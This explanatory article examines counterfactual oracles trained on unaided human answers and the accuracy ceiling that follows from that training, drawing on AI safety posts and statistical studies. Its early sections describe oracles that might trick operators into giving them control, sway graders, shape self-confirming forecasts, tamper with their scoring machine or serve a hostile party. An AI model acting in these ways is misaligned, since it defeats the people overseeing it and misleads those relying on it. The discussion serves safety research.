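# The capability ceiling of oracles trained on unaided human answers

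## How is an oracle trained on unaided human answers, and why would anyone do it?

In AI safety research, an oracle is an AI system that only answers people's questions. It cannot run programs, send messages or move money. Oracles appeal to researchers because a very capable system that acted freely could do harm in many ways, whereas an oracle affects the world only through what people do after reading its answers. Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017) pointed out in *Safe Uses of AI Oracles* that even a perfectly sealed oracle still has this influence, and that a knowledgeable enough one could trick or talk its operators into giving it more control.

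One proposal for dealing with this is to train the oracle to match unaided human answers, which people write without seeing the oracle's answer or getting help from any AI system. The oracle can't raise its score by swaying anyone, because the people who supply the target answers never see what it wrote. An obvious objection is that a machine that learns to reproduce human answers will be no better than the humans.

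### What goes wrong when people read first and grade afterwards

Chatbot developers commonly use reinforcement learning from human feedback: they have people rate a system's outputs, then train the system to produce outputs that rate highly. In *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, Bengio, Richardson and colleagues describe this method as rewarding outputs for their effects on the evaluators' preferences. When graders cannot tell a correct answer from a convincing wrong one, both can earn high ratings, and training strengthens both.

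How serious this is depends partly on how easily a machine can convince people. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, had AI systems and human persuaders try to change strangers' views on British policy questions in text conversations. The human persuaders included 56 elite competitive debaters, four of them world champions, who had picked the topics and done about eight hours of paid preparation. The debaters moved their listeners' agreement by 8.3 percentage points compared with a chat on a neutral topic, and the AI systems moved it 4.6 points further.

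Another of their results matters more for grading. Listeners could barely tell accurate claims from inaccurate ones. Their sense that their partner had made things up had almost no correlation (r = 0.05) with the share of the partner's claims that were false. The persuasive effects faded from 12.9 points just after the conversation to 1.9 points when Hackenburg and colleagues asked again five to ten months later, but a grader scores an answer minutes after reading it. The AI systems were told to persuade, and the listeners were online survey participants with no training as graders. The study therefore shows that AI systems have this ability, but it did not test whether training on ratings would bring it out in an oracle.

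Scoring the oracle against facts rather than human opinion does not avoid these problems if people read the prediction before the facts come in. Stuart Armstrong (2019), in *Predicting perverse donors*, calls a prediction self-confirming if it comes true once people generally know of it. In his example, the owner of a million-dollar company that earns a hundred thousand dollars a year asks a smart AI system to predict next year's profit. The system answers zero. The owner concludes that some disaster is coming, gives up and closes the company, and the profit is indeed zero. If the system had answered ten million, the owner might have put everything into the one wild gamble among the company's projects that could possibly earn so much. Either answer might score very well against the accounts at the end of the year.

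The donor in Armstrong's title shows how far such a loop can pull a forecast from the facts. He has already written a cheque for £1,000,000, but when he hears a prediction of the amount, he tears it up and writes one for a pound less than the prediction. The only accurate prediction is £0. If he instead adds a pound, up to a limit of £2,000,000, the only accurate prediction is the limit. The original cheque makes no difference in either case. Armstrong concedes that real donors don't behave like this and that most outcomes shift only a little when people hear a forecast. He worries about predictions that set people on a course they would not otherwise have considered, and about slow learning. Ordinary forecasts already change behaviour a bit, so a system that learns from their results will drift toward the more self-confirming ones and learn, case by case, how readers respond.

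More generally, according to *Underspecification of Oracle AI*, an oracle evaluated on accuracy has an incentive to make the world more predictable, whether or not its predictions are self-fulfilling. Heitzig (2026), in *Unbiased Canonical Set-Valued Oracles Via Lattice Theory*, notes that many different reports of a probability may each remain correct once announced. Heitzig accepts that an oracle influences people, since they consult it for that purpose, but sees a problem in the agency it gains when several self-consistent reports are available.

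### The procedure

The remedy is to score the oracle only when nobody has read its answer. Armstrong and O'Rourke named this design the counterfactual oracle. In their version, an automatic system waits for the outcome and compares the prediction with it. When the target is a human answer, one round goes as follows.

1. A question arrives, and the oracle writes its answer into protected storage.
2. A random draw, which the oracle has no means of foreseeing, makes this either a use episode or, with a small probability, a training episode.
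3. In a use episode people read the answer and do what they like with it. The oracle learns nothing from the result.
4. In a training episode the answer stays locked away. A person or a team receives the same question and answers it independently. Their answer is the label.
5. A simple program measures the distance between the label and the stored answer, and the training algorithm adjusts the oracle so as to make that distance smaller.

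Armstrong calls the locking away "erasure". Everything rests on a condition that Armstrong (2019), in *Oracles, sequence predictors, and self-confirming predictions*, puts as an equation. Write h for the history up to this point, e for the fact that erasure has happened, o for the observation that serves as the label, and p and p′ for any two predictions the oracle might have made. Then

P(o | h, e, p) = P(o | h, e, p′).

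The equation means that, given erasure, the probability of each possible label does not depend on what the oracle predicted. The analysts will write the same thing whether the oracle wrote zero or ten million, so the oracle can reduce its error only by bringing its answer closer to the label. Training does not enforce this independence. It depends on a well-built setup, and it fails if a technician glances at the stored answer and mentions it to the analysts.

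Armstrong and O'Rourke tested this design in a small experiment in which a basic neural network learned to predict the profits of 26 fictional companies. If nobody saw the prediction, the companies earned fixed amounts from 0 to 25. If the public saw it, a company earned 70% of its fixed amount plus 60% of whatever the network had predicted. For example, publishing a prediction of 6 for a company with a fixed amount of 6 would raise its profit to 7.8. The network was trained only on erased episodes, in which nobody saw the prediction, and its error on those fell to zero. Its error on published predictions never vanished, because it was forecasting what would happen if nobody read the forecast. Training on published predictions would have removed that error, but the network would then have had to predict 10.5 for the same company. That is the only prediction that confirms itself (0.7 × 6 +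 0.6 × 10.5 = 10.5), and it is 75% more than the company earns when nobody sees the prediction.

So a counterfactual oracle is, by design, somewhat wrong about the world in which people use it. This is a nuisance when the oracle predicts profit, but it matters much less when the oracle predicts a human answer, because the user usually wants to know what a competent person would have said without the oracle.

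Wei Dai (2019) restated the design in standard machine learning terms in *Counterfactual Oracles = online supervised learning with random selection of training episodes*. The training is supervised, so the system learns by reducing the distance between its output and a given label, not from rewards for the effects of its outputs. The labelling is independent, meaning the oracle has no causal influence on the label, though the labellers may see the question. Learning is online, so it never stops, and the oracle can eventually adjust when the questions or the world change. The training episodes are selected at random from the questions that actually come in.

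The last feature comes from Paul Christiano, who had developed much the same scheme under the name of counterfactual oversight. Developers usually collect labelled examples, train a system on them and then deploy it. The examples go out of date, and they may contain accidental patterns that later cases lack. *Counterfactual oversight vs. training data* proposes labelling a random subset of the live cases, selected only after the system has handled them. If the system cannot predict the selection, it cannot distinguish the cases it trains on from those people rely on, so good behaviour on the first must carry over to the second. The order matters because, if the selection came first and left some trace in the question, the system could answer one way in training and another in use. Christiano thinks most applications don't need the full scheme, which he treats as an extreme case to reason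 about, and he would be surprised if anyone ever had to select the cases with a cryptographic random number generator.

Random selection also keeps the human labour manageable. Christiano's *Human in counterfactual loop* describes a machine that acts on its prediction of what a human supervisor would tell it, and suggests a 0.001% chance of consulting the supervisor on any given decision. That is one human judgment per 100,000 decisions on average, so the supervisor can spend hours on each judgment, or pass it to a group, without holding up the machine. An oracle trained on unaided human answers works the same way, except that it predicts answers rather than instructions. A system with a weak grasp of how people think would need human labels far more often.

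The original design used facts, but an oracle may be trained on human answers instead, partly because facts are not always available. Armstrong and O'Rourke restrict their oracle to questions that an automatic system can score, so asking whether a medical treatment will work is useful only if somebody actually tries the treatment after an erasure. A human label exists for anything that a human can attempt. (A later section covers the merits of training on how events turned out.) Armstrong once offered $1,000 in prizes for good questions to put to an oracle, and Armstrong's *Results of $1,000 Oracle contest!* reports that Dai won the $350 prize for the counterfactual design. Armstrong wrote that the best suggestions used the oracle to automate or speed up difficult human work, by having it report what humans would have achieved had they done the work.

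### Two meanings of "unaided"

"Unaided" means that the people who write the label do not see the oracle's answer to the question and that they use no AI system at all. Withholding the oracle's answer ensures only the first of these.

Suppose the oracle's answer to a question about a company's profit is in storage, and the analyst who has to supply the label asks a second copy of the same oracle. The copy gives the same answer, the analyst trusts it and writes it down, and the program in step 5 finds a perfect match. It would have found one whether the oracle had answered zero or ten million. Erasure was supposed to stop the oracle from influencing the label, but the oracle now does so through the analyst, even though nobody has touched the stored answer. This puts it back in the position of the self-confirming predictor.

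In a closely related case, Armstrong and O'Rourke warn that when an erasure occurs, the operators must not put the same question to a second oracle. Let E₁ and E₂ be the events that the first and second oracles' answers go unread, and let F be the quantity in question. The operators want the expected value of F given both E₁ and E₂, with no influence from either oracle. But the first oracle is scored only on what happens after its own erasure, so it reports the expected value of F given E₁. If it expects people to turn to the second oracle, its report will reflect how the second oracle's answer will affect what they do. The same problem can arise between oracles with different owners, as covered in the section on whether independent answers can still be had.

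A ban on all AI help is broader than Armstrong's equation requires. An analyst could safely consult a chess engine that has no connection to the oracle, because this would not make the label depend on the oracle's answer. But it is hard to know which systems are unconnected. Two models that learned from similar data may give similar answers, and a research assistant may pass on text that the oracle wrote in last month's use episodes. A flat ban is easy to state, but it also deprives the human answerers of harmless tools. Bengio and colleagues set a similarly broad rule for their own design, a predictor that is supposed to have no stake in the outcomes it predicts. They rule out any loop in which the system's deployed outputs generate its training signal, or in which the results of deployment influence the choice of later predictors.

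### What remains unsolved, and what it costs

The procedure removes the training reward for manipulation, but it does not make an oracle completely safe, because it includes no check on the answers that people read in use episodes. Dai lists several remaining risks. An oracle may perform very badly, perhaps dangerously so, while it is still adjusting to a change in the questions. It may predict that a hostile party, such as a government or another AI system, will take control of its training signal, and give answers that benefit that party. It may also conclude that it is running in a simulation whose operators will control the signal, and give answers that benefit them. An imperfect prediction of a human might amount to a human-like agent with values no human has. Finally, training may produce a system that pursues a goal other than minimizing its error on the current question, which is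 known as the inner alignment problem.

Dai wrote in the post that reward hacking, meaning getting a high score by exploiting or tampering with the scoring, cannot happen if a secure and simple program computes the score, but later added a note withdrawing this claim. Alex Turner had objected in the comments that the score comes from a physical machine, which the oracle might in principle affect, and not from an ideal standard of correctness. Training could produce a system that reduces the true distance between answer and label, or one that reduces the number the machine records. The two behave identically as long as neither has an opportunity to tamper, so no number of training episodes can show which one training has produced.

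Dai notes that these difficulties also affect other ways of training a predictor. The complaint about ability, by contrast, arises from the choice of training target. Christiano saw it as an advantage of predicting human judgments that the predictor never needs superhuman ability, so good enough predictors are certain to exist by the time AI reaches a broadly human level. But this is discouraging for someone who wants a proof or a treatment that no human has found yet. The question is therefore how much the protection limits the oracle's ability. The limit is its capability ceiling, the best accuracy it can reach if it perfectly predicts what people write without it.

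## Does matching human answers limit the oracle to human ability?

The argument for a ceiling is that an oracle trained to match human answers scores best when it answers just as people do, so perfect training would make it a copy of them. *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning* (Guo, Yang and colleagues, 2025) makes the same argument about language models that learn from worked human solutions, whose performance it calls "inherently capped by the human-provided exemplars". The researchers rewarded their own model only for correct final answers and left the reasoning to it. Its score on the American Invitational Mathematics Examination, a competition for school students, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. Because this model had no human solutions to copy, its score does not show where the cap lies for a model that copies them. That depends on what counts as human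 ability and on how the oracle turns its knowledge of human answers into a single answer.

### Four meanings of "human level"

*An AI Which Imitates Humans Can Beat Humans* (Cunningham, 2023) gives four standards by which a machine might count as superhuman. Each compares the machine's mean squared error over a set of questions with a different measure of human error. In the table below, a is the correct answer, hᵢ is person i's answer, m is the number of people, and E is the average over questions.

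The last two columns show an invented example in which Ann and Ben each answer two questions. The correct answer to both is 100. Ben answers 120 and then 100. Ann answers 100 and then 140 or 120, depending on the column.

| Standard | Human error that the machine must not exceed | Formula | Ann answers 100, 140 | Ann answers 100, 120 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weak | The average person's error | (1/m) Σ E[(a − hᵢ)²] | 500 | 200 |
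| Medium | The error of the averaged answer | E[(a − (1/m) Σ hᵢ)²] | 250 | 100 |
| Strong | The best single person's error | minᵢ E[(a − hᵢ)²] | 200 | 200 |
| Super-strong | The error of the best person on each question | E[minᵢ (a − hᵢ)²] | 0 | 0 |

The averaged answer does worse than the best single person in one column and better in the other. When Ann answers 140, she is a much worse estimator than Ben, so averaging her answers with his gives a larger error than using his alone (250 against 200). When she answers 120, the two are equally good but go wrong on different questions, so their average has a smaller error than either of them (100 against 200). Cunningham therefore notes that the medium and strong standards have no fixed order. The strong standard is harder than the medium one when a group has one outstanding member, and easier when the members are equally good and their errors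 are scattered.

Cunningham thinks that a machine trained by imitation can easily reach the weak, medium and strong standards by reducing noise and combining people's expertise, but that the super-strong standard needs something more, such as joining facts that no one person knows all of. In a small group, though, averaging alone can meet the super-strong standard. If the true answer is 100 and Ann answers 80 and Ben 120, their average is exactly right and beats both of them on that question. In a large group, somebody nearly always lands close to the truth, often by luck, so the super-strong standard becomes almost as hard to meet as perfection.

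There are also questions on which human answers define what is correct. Cunningham's example is the meaning of a sentence, which is roughly whatever the average reader takes it to mean. Content moderation is similar, because a company usually defines the right decision as the majority vote of its paid raters or the considered judgment of a senior employee. A machine may still outperform individual people by being more consistent, or outperform amateurs by matching experts. But no answer can be better than the one that defines correctness, so an oracle loses nothing by matching it. The ceiling matters for questions on which everyone can be wrong, such as whether a treatment works, whether a proof is valid or what next year's profit will be.

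### What a perfect learner outputs

Suppose someone asks how many days a bridge repair will take, and the correct answer is 100. Unaided human answers average 110 days, with a standard deviation of 30. The 10-day overestimate is people's shared error, and the scatter of individual answers around 110 is their independent error.

What the oracle learns from these people depends on how the program in the training episode measures the distance between its answer and the label. Suppose the program squares the difference. If the oracle answers x and the label is y, its expected loss is

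E[(x − y)²] = (x − 110)² + 30².

The oracle cannot change the 30², which comes from the scatter of the labels. It can only shrink the first term, which it does by answering 110. An oracle trained with squared loss therefore learns to give the mean of the human answers.

Other measures of distance lead to other answers. *Making and Evaluating Point Forecasts* (Gneiting, 2009) explains that a forecaster minimizing absolute error should report the median. If only an exact match counts, as in a multiple-choice test, the best report is the most common answer. These reports can differ greatly when human answers are skewed. If nine experts expect a technology in 10 years and a tenth expects it in 1,000, squared loss leads the oracle to answer 109 years and absolute loss leads it to answer 10.

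Gneiting shows with a simulation how easily people overlook this. An imaginary statistician knows the process that generates a volatile asset price and always predicts its true mean, while an imaginary pessimist predicts 0.05 every day. Over 100,000 forecasts, the statistician had the lower squared error (5.07 against 7.61), but the pessimist had a slightly lower absolute error (0.96 against 0.97). The statistician did worse on absolute error because the median minimises its expected value, and the median of this process is less than half its mean. A developer who trains an oracle on human answers also chooses between targets such as the mean and the median, knowingly or not, when picking a loss.

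Language models usually learn with a loss that preserves more information. The oracle gives a probability to every possible answer and pays a penalty equal to minus the logarithm of the probability it gave to the label. Suppose 60% of people answer B and 40% answer A. If the oracle gives B a probability of q, its expected loss is

−0.6 ln q − 0.4 ln(1 − q),

which is lowest at q = 0.6. There it comes to 0.67. An oracle that gave B a probability of 0.9 would lose 0.98 on average, because it would pay heavily whenever a person answered A. This logarithmic loss is an example of a strictly proper scoring rule, which *Proper local scoring rules* (2011) defines as one whose expected penalty has a single minimum, at the true distribution. So a perfect learner under log loss ends up with the whole distribution of human answers, including how many people hold each wrong view.

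The operators must also choose an output rule, which turns the oracle's distribution over answers into the single number that someone asking about the bridge wants. The oracle can draw an answer at random with the learned probabilities, report the mean, or report the most common answer. Operators can switch between these rules without further training if the oracle was trained on log loss, but an oracle trained on squared loss can only report the mean, because it never learned the rest of the distribution.

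### Why a sampling oracle cannot beat its best answerer

An oracle that samples answers as a random person would. For the bridge repair, a person's expected squared error is

(110 − 100)² + 30² = 1,000,

the square of the shared error plus the variance of the independent error. The sampling oracle draws from the same distribution, so its expected squared error is also 1,000. Perfect training has given it nothing beyond the ability to replace a randomly chosen analyst.

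Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *Transcendence*, prove that this holds for any way of scoring answers. Their setting has k experts, and each question goes to one of them at random, with equal chances. Write fᵢ for the probabilities with which expert i gives each possible answer. A learner with unlimited data and no limit on what it can represent will minimize its log loss by learning the average of these, f̂ = (1/k) Σ fᵢ. Let R be the expected score over a set of test questions. Then

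R(f̂) = (1/k) Σ R(fᵢ) ≤ maxᵢ R(fᵢ).

The equality holds because expected scores are linear in probabilities, so a system that copies Ann half the time and Ben half the time earns the average of their scores. The inequality holds because an average cannot exceed the largest number in it. This is their Proposition 1, and it means that at least one expert always does as well as the oracle or better. In Cunningham's terms, the sampling oracle meets the weak standard exactly. It equals the best expert only if all the experts are equally good.

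More data or a bigger model would not change this, since the proof already assumes unlimited amounts of both. The important assumption is that the experts are equally likely to answer every question. The proof still works if Ann supplies more labels than Ben, as long as her share is the same on every question, but it fails if the operators send each question to whoever knows most about it. In the first version of the example above, Ann answers the first question correctly and Ben the second. If the labels for each question came only from the person who gets it right, a sampling oracle would have no error, while Ben, the better of the two overall, has an error of 200. Zhang and colleagues mention that unequal weighting might allow a model to surpass its experts, but leave the analysis to later work. The weighting matters in practice for an oracle because its operators decide who writes the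 answer in a training episode.

### How far the mean and the most common answer escape the proof

Proposition 1 depends on the oracle's passing on the human distribution unchanged. An oracle that reports the mean does not do this. It always answers 110 to the bridge question, so its squared error is

(110 − 100)² = 100,

a tenth of the error of the people it learned from. The independent error has dropped out, and the shared error remains.

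Whether the oracle's squared error of 100 counts as superhuman depends on the standard. It meets the weak standard, which requires an error below 1,000. It exactly matches the accuracy of a very large group's average answer, because the oracle gives that average. Suppose all the answerers tend to overestimate repair times by the same amount, with the same scatter. Then each has an average squared error of about 1,000 over many such questions, and the oracle beats every one of them. But if the group includes an engineer who always comes within five days, her squared error is at most 25 and she beats the oracle. The oracle has learned her answers too, but they make up a small part of the average.

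The gain also depends on people disagreeing, with one another or with themselves. In Cunningham's simple model, one person writes down everything she has observed, and a machine with the same prior assumptions learns from her records. The machine then answers every question exactly as she would. If she records only part of what she has seen, the machine does worse than she does on questions her records leave out. When one person always answers a question the same way, a random draw from her answers, their mean and the most common answer are identical, and no output rule can improve on her.

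Reporting the most common answer can also help, and it works for written answers that can't be averaged. Zhang and colleagues analyse it through the sampling temperature, a setting that controls how strongly a model favours its most likely outputs. As the temperature approaches zero, the model always picks the most likely answer, which amounts to a majority vote among the experts it learned from. Their Proposition 2 is that a model beats its best expert at every sufficiently low temperature if and only if this vote does. They confirmed that this can happen by using chess models that outplayed everyone in their training data, as the next section describes. *A Taxonomy of Transcendence* (Abreu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) calls this effect "skill denoising" and distinguishes it from two other ways a model can outdo its sources, skill selection and skill generalization.

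By squared error, the mean of people's answers is never worse than the average person, whatever mistakes people make, but a majority vote has no such guarantee. Suppose 40% of people choose the correct option A on a multiple-choice question, while 60% share a misconception and choose B. An oracle that samples from human answers is right 40% of the time, just like a random person. An oracle that gives the most common answer always chooses B, which is wrong, so it fails even the weak standard.

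The outcome would be the opposite if the same 60% had made different mistakes, with 30% choosing B and 30% choosing C. People are still right only 40% of the time, and so is a sampling oracle, but A is now the most common answer, so the oracle that reports the most common answer is always right. Zhang and colleagues illustrate this with two players who each usually make a different bad move. The good move still has the highest probability when the two players' probabilities are averaged.

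An oracle may be unable to tell from the human answers alone when to distrust the majority, because a split of 60% to 40% looks the same whether the larger group is right or wrong. Someone who knew that people overestimate repair times by 10% could correct the estimate of 110 to 100, but they would need data from finished repairs to know this.

### The penalty on true answers

Suppose now that the oracle has this evidence. It has studied records of past repairs, knows that people are too pessimistic, and works out that this one will take 100 days. In a training episode, its answer of 100 meets a label drawn from human answers with mean 110 and standard deviation 30. Its expected loss is

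(100 − 110)² + 30² = 1,000,

while an oracle that answers 110 has an expected loss of only 900. Training therefore pushes the oracle away from the truth and toward the human mean. Any answer between 100 and 120 scores better than the truth, and 120, which is 20 days wrong, scores exactly as well as the truth does.

The difference between the two losses is 100, the square of the shared error. In general, if t is the truth and μ is the mean human answer, reporting t gives a loss (μ − t)² higher than reporting μ. The oracle would learn to answer 110 whether the standard deviation of human answers was 3 or 300, because scatter adds the same amount to the loss of every answer. If people's errors were entirely independent, μ would equal t and the true answer would have the lowest loss.

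The shared error determines the ceiling exactly. An oracle that meets its squared-loss target perfectly still has a squared error equal to the square of the shared error. A better model of the world cannot reduce this error, because answering truthfully would raise the oracle's expected training loss by the same amount. Erasure does not help, because the analysts' labels would average 110 with or without it.

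Log loss also penalizes correct answers. On the question where 60% of people hold the misconception, an oracle that matches the human split has an expected loss of 0.67. If it learns that A is correct and gives A a probability of 0.9, its expected loss rises to 1.42. If it gives A a probability of 1, its loss is infinite the first time a person answers B. An oracle that knows A is correct could still achieve the lowest expected loss, but only by reporting the share of people who would answer A.

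Testing a finished oracle against human answers raises the same problem. Cunningham points out that most benchmarks for recognizing objects in photographs use human labels as the truth, although people sometimes see a dog where there is none. A system that corrected their mistakes would lose marks on such a benchmark. Cunningham suggests taking new photographs of known dogs, or blurring existing photographs, so that testers know the right answer without relying on what people see in the test image.

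### Could the oracle learn to tell the truth anyway?

Training on human answers penalizes truthful answers only where people are wrong. On questions people reliably get right, an oracle that tells the truth and one that predicts people can score equally well, so training might produce either. *a naive alignment strategy and optimism about generalization* describes a plan built on this possibility. The developers train an AI only on questions humans can answer reliably, and hope that it learns to report what it knows and keeps doing so on questions no human could answer. The post treats an AI that predicts people instead as a serious danger, because it also gets a low loss in training but gives poor answers where people would be mistaken. If the training answers contain predictable errors, predicting people scores better than honesty.

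An oracle trained on unaided human answers is unlikely to benefit from this plan. Its training episodes are a random sample of the questions people ask, so the labels contain people's mistakes. Operators could remove some errors by dropping the questions on which the answerers feel unsure, but people who share a misconception may feel no doubt. Dropping questions would also weaken the protection that random selection gives, since the oracle could predict which questions never receive a label.

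Even a correct label can favour predicting the human over answering honestly if the label is written text. A commenter on the post notes that a correct answer can be worded in many ways and the AI has to pick the wording the human would use, which takes a fairly good model of how the person thinks to do well. The post's author agrees that making honest answering the best policy requires something clever, and proposes penalizing an answer only when it is unambiguously worse than another.

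A comment under *a problem and three ideas*, an earlier post on the same problem, explains that the honest policy and the human-predicting one must score exactly the same, or the human-predicting one will win wherever the labels are wrong. But to apply this remedy to the oracle, someone would have to read its answer, compare it with another and decide which was worse. The oracle could then raise its score by persuading that person, which training on unaided answers was meant to prevent.

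## How much is gained when independent human errors cancel?

Averaging people's answers removes only the independent part of their error. The larger that part is, the more an oracle that reports the average human answer can outdo a single person. In the bridge example, independent error made up 900 of the 1,000 units of squared error. Statisticians usually describe the split between independent and shared error as a correlation between people's errors, which makes it easy to calculate how much each extra answerer improves the average.

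### The error of an average

Suppose everyone has the same expected squared error, v. Let r be the correlation between two people's errors, meaning the average product of their errors divided by v. When r is 0, one person's error doesn't help predict another's, and when r is 1, everyone makes the same error.

The error of an average of n answers is the sum of the n individual errors divided by n. Squaring that sum produces n terms in which a person's error multiplies itself, each worth v on average, and n(n − 1) terms in which two different people's errors multiply, each worth rv. The expected squared error of the average is therefore

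(1/n²)[nv + n(n − 1)rv] = v[r + (1 − r)/n].

With v = 1,000 and r = 0.1, the mean squared error is 1,000 for one person and 190 for ten, and it approaches 100 as the crowd grows. The typical error falls from about 32 days for one person to 14 for ten, and approaches 10 for very large crowds.

| Answers averaged | r = 0 | r = 0.1 | r = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| 2 | 500 | 550 | 750 |
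| 10 | 100 | 190 | 550 |
| 100 | 10 | 109 | 505 |
| No limit | 0 | 100 | 500 |

A group of n people achieves all but 1/n of the possible improvement, whatever the correlation between their errors, so ten people achieve 90% of it. After that, lowering the correlation helps far more than adding people. Two people with uncorrelated errors do as well as an infinitely large crowd whose errors have a correlation of 0.5.

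The limit of 100 is the square of the shared error in the bridge example. Two analysts' errors there are 10 + a and 10 + b, where a and b are unrelated personal deviations that average zero. The average product of the two errors is 10² = 100, and dividing by v = 1,000 gives r = 0.1. Shared error and correlation between answerers therefore describe the same thing, and rv is always the part of v that remains after averaging.

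The ordinary correlation coefficient can hide an error that everyone shares, because it subtracts each person's average error before comparing people. If everyone overestimated every repair by 10 days, the coefficient would be zero, and the errors would seem to cancel completely. The r in the formula therefore has to be calculated from the full errors, measured from the truth.

### Why the oracle does not need many answers to each question

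In Cunningham's model, random noise averages out once the machine has enough answers to each question. An oracle may get only one answer to each question, since a training episode yields one label and live questions seldom repeat. It can still find the average because it learns one rule for many questions. If one analyst is too gloomy about a bridge and another is too hopeful about a similar bridge, their labels push the rule's estimates in opposite directions, and their personal errors cancel much as if both had judged the same bridge.

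Suppose the oracle fits a formula with ten coefficients, for the bridge's length, age, material and so on, by minimizing squared error. If the labels scatter with a variance of 900 around a mean that the formula can match, the scatter adds roughly 900 × 10/N to the oracle's squared error after N labelled questions. The added error is 100 after 90 labels, 10 after 900 and 1 after 9,000. The shared error adds another 100 in each case, for totals of 200, 110 and 101.

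If the scatter doubled from 30 days to 60, the oracle would need four times as many labels for the same accuracy, but its error would still approach 100. Independent noise increases the amount of data the oracle needs but doesn't change its capability ceiling. The exact rule holds for simple formulas but not for large neural networks, which have far more than ten coefficients. Any learner also needs questions that resemble one another, so pooling helps little with a question unlike all the others.

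### Models that beat the judges they copy

Psychologists measured a gain of this kind decades before language models existed. Goldberg (1970), in *Man versus Model of Man*, noted that a clinician who sees the same case twice may judge it differently because of boredom, fatigue, illness or distraction. A formula that captured the clinician's general approach would apply it identically every time. Goldberg asked whether such a formula could be more accurate than the clinician, even though it was built without any correct diagnoses.

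The data came from 861 psychiatric patients at seven hospitals and clinics, all clearly diagnosed as either psychotic or neurotic. Every patient had completed the MMPI, a personality questionnaire that produces 11 scale scores. Using only these scores, 29 clinical psychologists rated how psychotic each patient seemed. Goldberg then fitted a weighted sum of the 11 scores to each clinician's ratings. This is close to how an oracle is trained, because he fitted the weights to human judgments and used the real diagnoses only to check accuracy afterwards.

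For 25 of the 29 clinicians (86%), the model's ratings correlated more strongly with the real diagnoses than the clinician's own ratings did. When Goldberg built the models from a tenth of the profiles and tested them on the other profiles, which the models had not learned from, the model still did better in 72% of the comparisons.

| Source of the rating | Correlation with the real diagnosis |
|---|---|
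| Best weighted sum, fitted to the diagnoses themselves | 0.46 |
| Most accurate model of a clinician | 0.43 |
| Most accurate clinician | 0.39 |
| Average of all 29 clinicians | 0.35 |
| Model of that average | 0.33 |
| Typical model of a clinician | 0.31 |
| Typical clinician | 0.28 |

Most models beat the clinicians they were modelled on, but only slightly. The margin was small because a model gains from perfect consistency but loses any sound judgment that a weighted sum can't express. An equation in the paper separates these two effects, and for the typical clinician its published components give a gain of about 0.07 and a loss of about 0.05. Averaging the 29 clinicians had already removed much of their inconsistency, so a model of the average gained only about 0.04 and lost about 0.05. A neural network with enough labels could also learn the subtler judgments, so an oracle would probably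 gain more from consistency than these simple models did.

The average of 29 clinicians reached 0.35, still well below the 0.46 possible with the same 11 scores. The clinicians as a group gave the scores the wrong weights, and the model of their average reproduced those weights. Goldberg quotes an earlier warning from the psychologists Lee Cronbach and Goldine Gleser that when judges share misconceptions about the value of the information, a model of them will misuse it too.

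*The Success of Linear Bootstrapping Models* (Kaufmann and Wittmann, 2016) pooled 35 studies of this kind, covering 1,110 models and 52 tasks, from predicting bankruptcies to forecasting hail. The models were more accurate than the humans in 42 of the tasks, and their correlation with the right answer was 0.07 higher on average. The gain was 0.12 for novices and 0.03 for experts, though the margins of error overlap and the experts' margin includes zero. There was no gain in the four tasks of forecasting temperature and rainfall.

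After correcting for measurement error and similar distortions, Kaufmann and Wittmann put the gain at 0.23. That estimate comes from a subset of the studies, so it can't be compared directly with the 0.07. Both figures are averages over tasks that differ widely in what matters here, how noisy the judges are.

### What happens when answerers hear one another

Models of judges mostly remove the noise within one person's judgments. The better-known effect, called the wisdom of crowds, is that errors cancel between people. According to *Self-serving incentives impair collective decisions by increasing conformity*, the first demonstration used guesses of an ox's weight from a contest at a country fair. The average guess, published in 1907, was close to the true weight.

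In *How social influence can undermine the wisdom of crowd effect*, Lorenz, Rauhut and colleagues (2011) tested how this effect changes when people learn what others think. They put 144 students in Zurich into groups of 12 and asked six factual questions about geography and crime, such as the population density of Switzerland. Each student sat in a closed cubicle, answered every question five times and earned money for estimates close to the truth. Between rounds, the students saw nothing of one another's answers on two of the questions, the group's average on another two, and everyone's estimates on the last two.

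Seeing other people's answers made the students' estimates converge strongly. The error of the group's combined answer fell slightly, mostly when students saw the average, but the drop was not significant. The students still became more confident. An outsider who consulted such a group might mistake its close agreement for accuracy.

The variance formula shows how this can happen. With 12 people, v = 1,000 and r = 0.1, the group's average has an expected squared error of 175. If each person moves halfway toward that average, each person's expected squared error falls from 1,000 to about 381, and the correlation between their errors rises from 0.1 to about 0.41. The average itself doesn't change, so its expected squared error is still 175.

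Social influence matters less for an oracle if the discussion stays within one team. A team that talks for a week and submits one agreed answer has supplied one label, and its errors can still cancel against those of other teams answering other questions. Errors cancel less well when the same influence reaches all the teams. Research since 2011 is also mixed on whether social influence helps or hurts. *The distribution of initial estimates moderates the effect of social influence* notes that some studies found it improved group estimates, while others found herding and systematic bias.

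Lorenz and colleagues express the value of disagreement through an identity called the diversity prediction theorem. The squared error of the average answer equals the average squared error of the individuals minus the variance of their answers. For the bridge, that is 100 = 1,000 − 900. Recruiting people who disagree more does not necessarily make the average more accurate. As *The Curious Anomaly of Skewed Judgment Distributions and Systematic Error* points out, the identity holds whatever people answer, and individual error can grow along with diversity. If the operators recruited amateurs whose answers also averaged 110 days but had a standard deviation of 50 days instead of 30, the squared error of the average would be 2,600 − 2,500 = 100, the same as before.

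In the Zurich data, the gain also depends heavily on the kind of average. Switzerland had 184 people per square kilometre. The ordinary mean of the students' answers was 2,644, because a few students guessed the wrong order of magnitude and raised it. The geometric mean, which averages the logarithms of the answers, was 132. Across the whole experiment, the ordinary mean was closer to the truth than an individual's first estimate in only 21.3% of cases. On the logarithmic scale, the figure was 77.1%. An oracle trained on these students' answers with squared loss would report about 14 times the true density, but if trained on the logarithms of the answers, it would come within 30%.

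### Chess models that outplay their teachers

Answers that are moves, words or names can't be averaged, so the oracle has to rely on the most common answer. Zhang and colleagues used chess to test whether a model that only imitates people can surpass all of them in this way.

A chess model trained on human games gives every possible next move a probability. Sampling at temperature τ usually means raising each probability to the power 1/τ, rescaling the results to sum to 1, and drawing a move at random using these new probabilities. In the earlier split, 40% of people are right and two wrong answers attract 30% each. With those probabilities, lowering the temperature from 1 to 0.5 raises the model's accuracy from 40% to 47%. At 0.1 it is right about 90% of the time, and at 0.001 practically always.

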